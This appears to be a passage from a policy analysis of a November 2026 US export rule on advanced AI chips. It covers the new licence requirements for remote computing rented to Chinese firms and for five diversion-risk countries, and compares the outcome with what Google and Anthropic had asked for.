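The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Like the diffusion rule, it is an interim final rule, and BIS used a 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice, Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, although BIS normally writes export controls itself.

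The repeal ended the worldwide licence requirement, the caps on countries and the percentage limits on American cloud companies. It also removed the control on model weights, and no other export control replaced it. The withdrawn March draft did not cover weights either. Developers now decide how well to protect a model in a foreign data centre, unless another law or a contract binds them. The government can still act against particular models, as it did in June 2026 when it restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's.

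BIS kept two parts of the diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One is a licence exception for chip manufacturing. The other applies American rules worldwide to advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Without this second part, BIS would have much less control over a chip that moves from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States.

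The licence requirements for China, the Gulf states and some other countries also returned to their earlier form. An American cloud company that wants to build in Saudi Arabia therefore still needs the US government's permission. Universal validated status would have given it that permission for many countries at once.

### Licences for data centres with Chinese customers

BIS had treated remote computing as outside its export rules since a 2009 opinion on cloud computing, a position it confirmed in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule requires a licence for large rentals to Chinese companies, but small rentals still don't need one.

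An exporter needs a licence for chips if it knows they will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is Chinese. Officials decide each application on its merits, so the rule does not ban renting computing power to these companies outright.

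"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That many H100s would cost about $18 million at the price Anthropic gave in its comment on small orders. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model. The threshold is thus far below what a developer needs to train a leading model, and less than half the diffusion rule's yearly limit for small orders.

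The licence requirement covers running models as well as training them. This is stricter than the diffusion rule, which restricted renting chips to Chinese companies mainly for training the largest models. A company on the scale of Megaspeed would far exceed the new threshold.

A data centre can also come under the rule after it has received its chips. If it starts with only Malaysian customers and later wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer, its owner or operator must get a licence before doing so. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions".

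BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it saw less danger in them. The exemption spares many ordinary businesses, but it may be hard to enforce. The same chips can run other kinds of model, so an operator or inspector would have to know what a customer uses them for.

### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said these countries were included because they had a higher than normal risk of diversion. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand feature in the smuggling cases discussed earlier. However, Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) pointed out that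 BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice. The reason for including Brazil is the least clear from the public record.

Companies with headquarters in the United States, and their subsidiaries, do not need these licences if the exporter reports the shipment. This exclusion applies only to the licences for the five countries. An American company still needs a licence if its data centre in Malaysia provides more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer. A few invented cases show how the two requirements work together:

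| Case | Licence needed under the new requirements? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports 500 H100s for local customers | Yes |
| An American company sends 50,000 H100s to its own site in Malaysia for local customers | No, but the exporter must report the shipment |
| The American company's site later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
| A Chinese online shop rents 1,000 H100s there for product recommendations | No |
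| A Swiss company imports 50,000 H100s for Swiss customers | No |

The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and further limits on chips on countries that tolerate evasion. The new rule relies more on the threat of punishment than the diffusion rule did, which offered governments a higher cap in return for assurances.

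Chip factories and packaging companies must also presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer comes from a country that needs a licence for such chips. The provision is meant to stop Chinese designers from having advanced chips made abroad, as Huawei reportedly did in Taiwan.

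### Whose requests the government met

The table sets the outcome against what Google and Anthropic asked for in March and April 2025.

| Request | Company | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Less burden on American cloud companies | Google | Location limits and security conditions gone; no licences for the five countries |
| Legitimate access to foreign markets | Google | No caps; licences still needed for the Gulf |
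| Closer work with other governments | Google | Threats against countries that tolerate evasion |
| Faster licences | Google | No change in the rule, which adds new applications |
| More resources for BIS | Both | Nothing in the rule |
| Keep and enforce the diffusion rule | Anthropic | Repealed without enforcement |
| A lower limit on small orders | Anthropic | Licences in the five countries; no limit in countries such as Switzerland |
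| Agreements with high-risk countries that host large data centres | Anthropic | Not required |
| Action against Chinese companies' remote use of chips | Anthropic | Licences above 12 million TPP |
| Restrictions on certain model weights | Anthropic | Control removed |

Google did well on its main complaint, and the exclusion even gives American cloud companies an advantage over competitors from allied countries. Under the diffusion rule, a French or Japanese company could have held the same universal status as Google. Such a company now needs a licence for its chips in Malaysia, while Google does not.

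Google must now find out who ultimately owns its larger cloud customers abroad and track how much computing power the Chinese ones use. It may also have to turn some of them away or wait for a licence. These duties are narrower than the diffusion rule's because they don't depend on where a company keeps the rest of its chips and don't impose a security standard on every site.

Anthropic got only part of what it wanted. The licences for the five countries address the smuggling routes through Southeast Asia, and the data centre requirement addresses rentals. In 2025 Anthropic wanted high-risk countries to act against remote use as a condition for hosting large sites. The new rule puts that duty on exporters and data centres instead, which is closer to what Anthropic requested in its 2026 paper on competition with China.

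But the government rejected the rest of Anthropic's 2025 case for the diffusion rule. American companies no longer have to keep half of their computing power at home, and they can build a large site in Malaysia without any agreement between the US and Malaysian governments. The government also rejected Anthropic's position on model weights. The repeal removed the limits Google had complained about, along with protections against theft that it had never publicly opposed.

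There is no public evidence that either company caused these changes. In the May 2025 announcement, Kessler called the Biden administration's AI policies "counterproductive", a word Google had used about the effects of export rules two months earlier, but the word is common in such disputes. Nvidia, Oracle, trade groups and allied governments had also objected to the diffusion rule, and the administration had its own reasons to drop its predecessor's policy.

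The same caution applies to Anthropic and remote access. Drafters at BIS had worried about this problem for years, and by late 2026 members of Congress were pressing for action on diversion. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the new rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Neither Google nor Anthropic is known to have reacted publicly to the rule, though either may have given the government its views privately.

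### Terms still in dispute

The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider commenting on the threshold of 12 million TPP (total processing performance) and on how the rule adds up computing power across sites. The rule counts "linked data centers" together if their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

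The definition matters because a customer could split its rentals across sites to stay below the threshold. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s at each of ten sites is below the threshold at every one, but if the sites count as linked, its total of 7,000 is more than nine times the threshold. Training one model across distant sites is difficult because the machines must exchange data constantly, but it is easy to run a trained model for different users at separate sites. A broad definition would catch more of these arrangements but would be harder for honest operators to follow.

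The legal status of past rentals is also in dispute. Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's statements about earlier data centre projects with Chinese customers "contestable". Operators can cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014, while BIS can cite its May 2025 policy statement, though that was narrow in scope.

It is also unclear which existing services must have a licence by February, and how the exemption for recommender systems applies to them. The comment period closes less than a month before that deadline, so operators may have to apply for a licence, or drop their Chinese customers, before they know whether BIS will change the terms.
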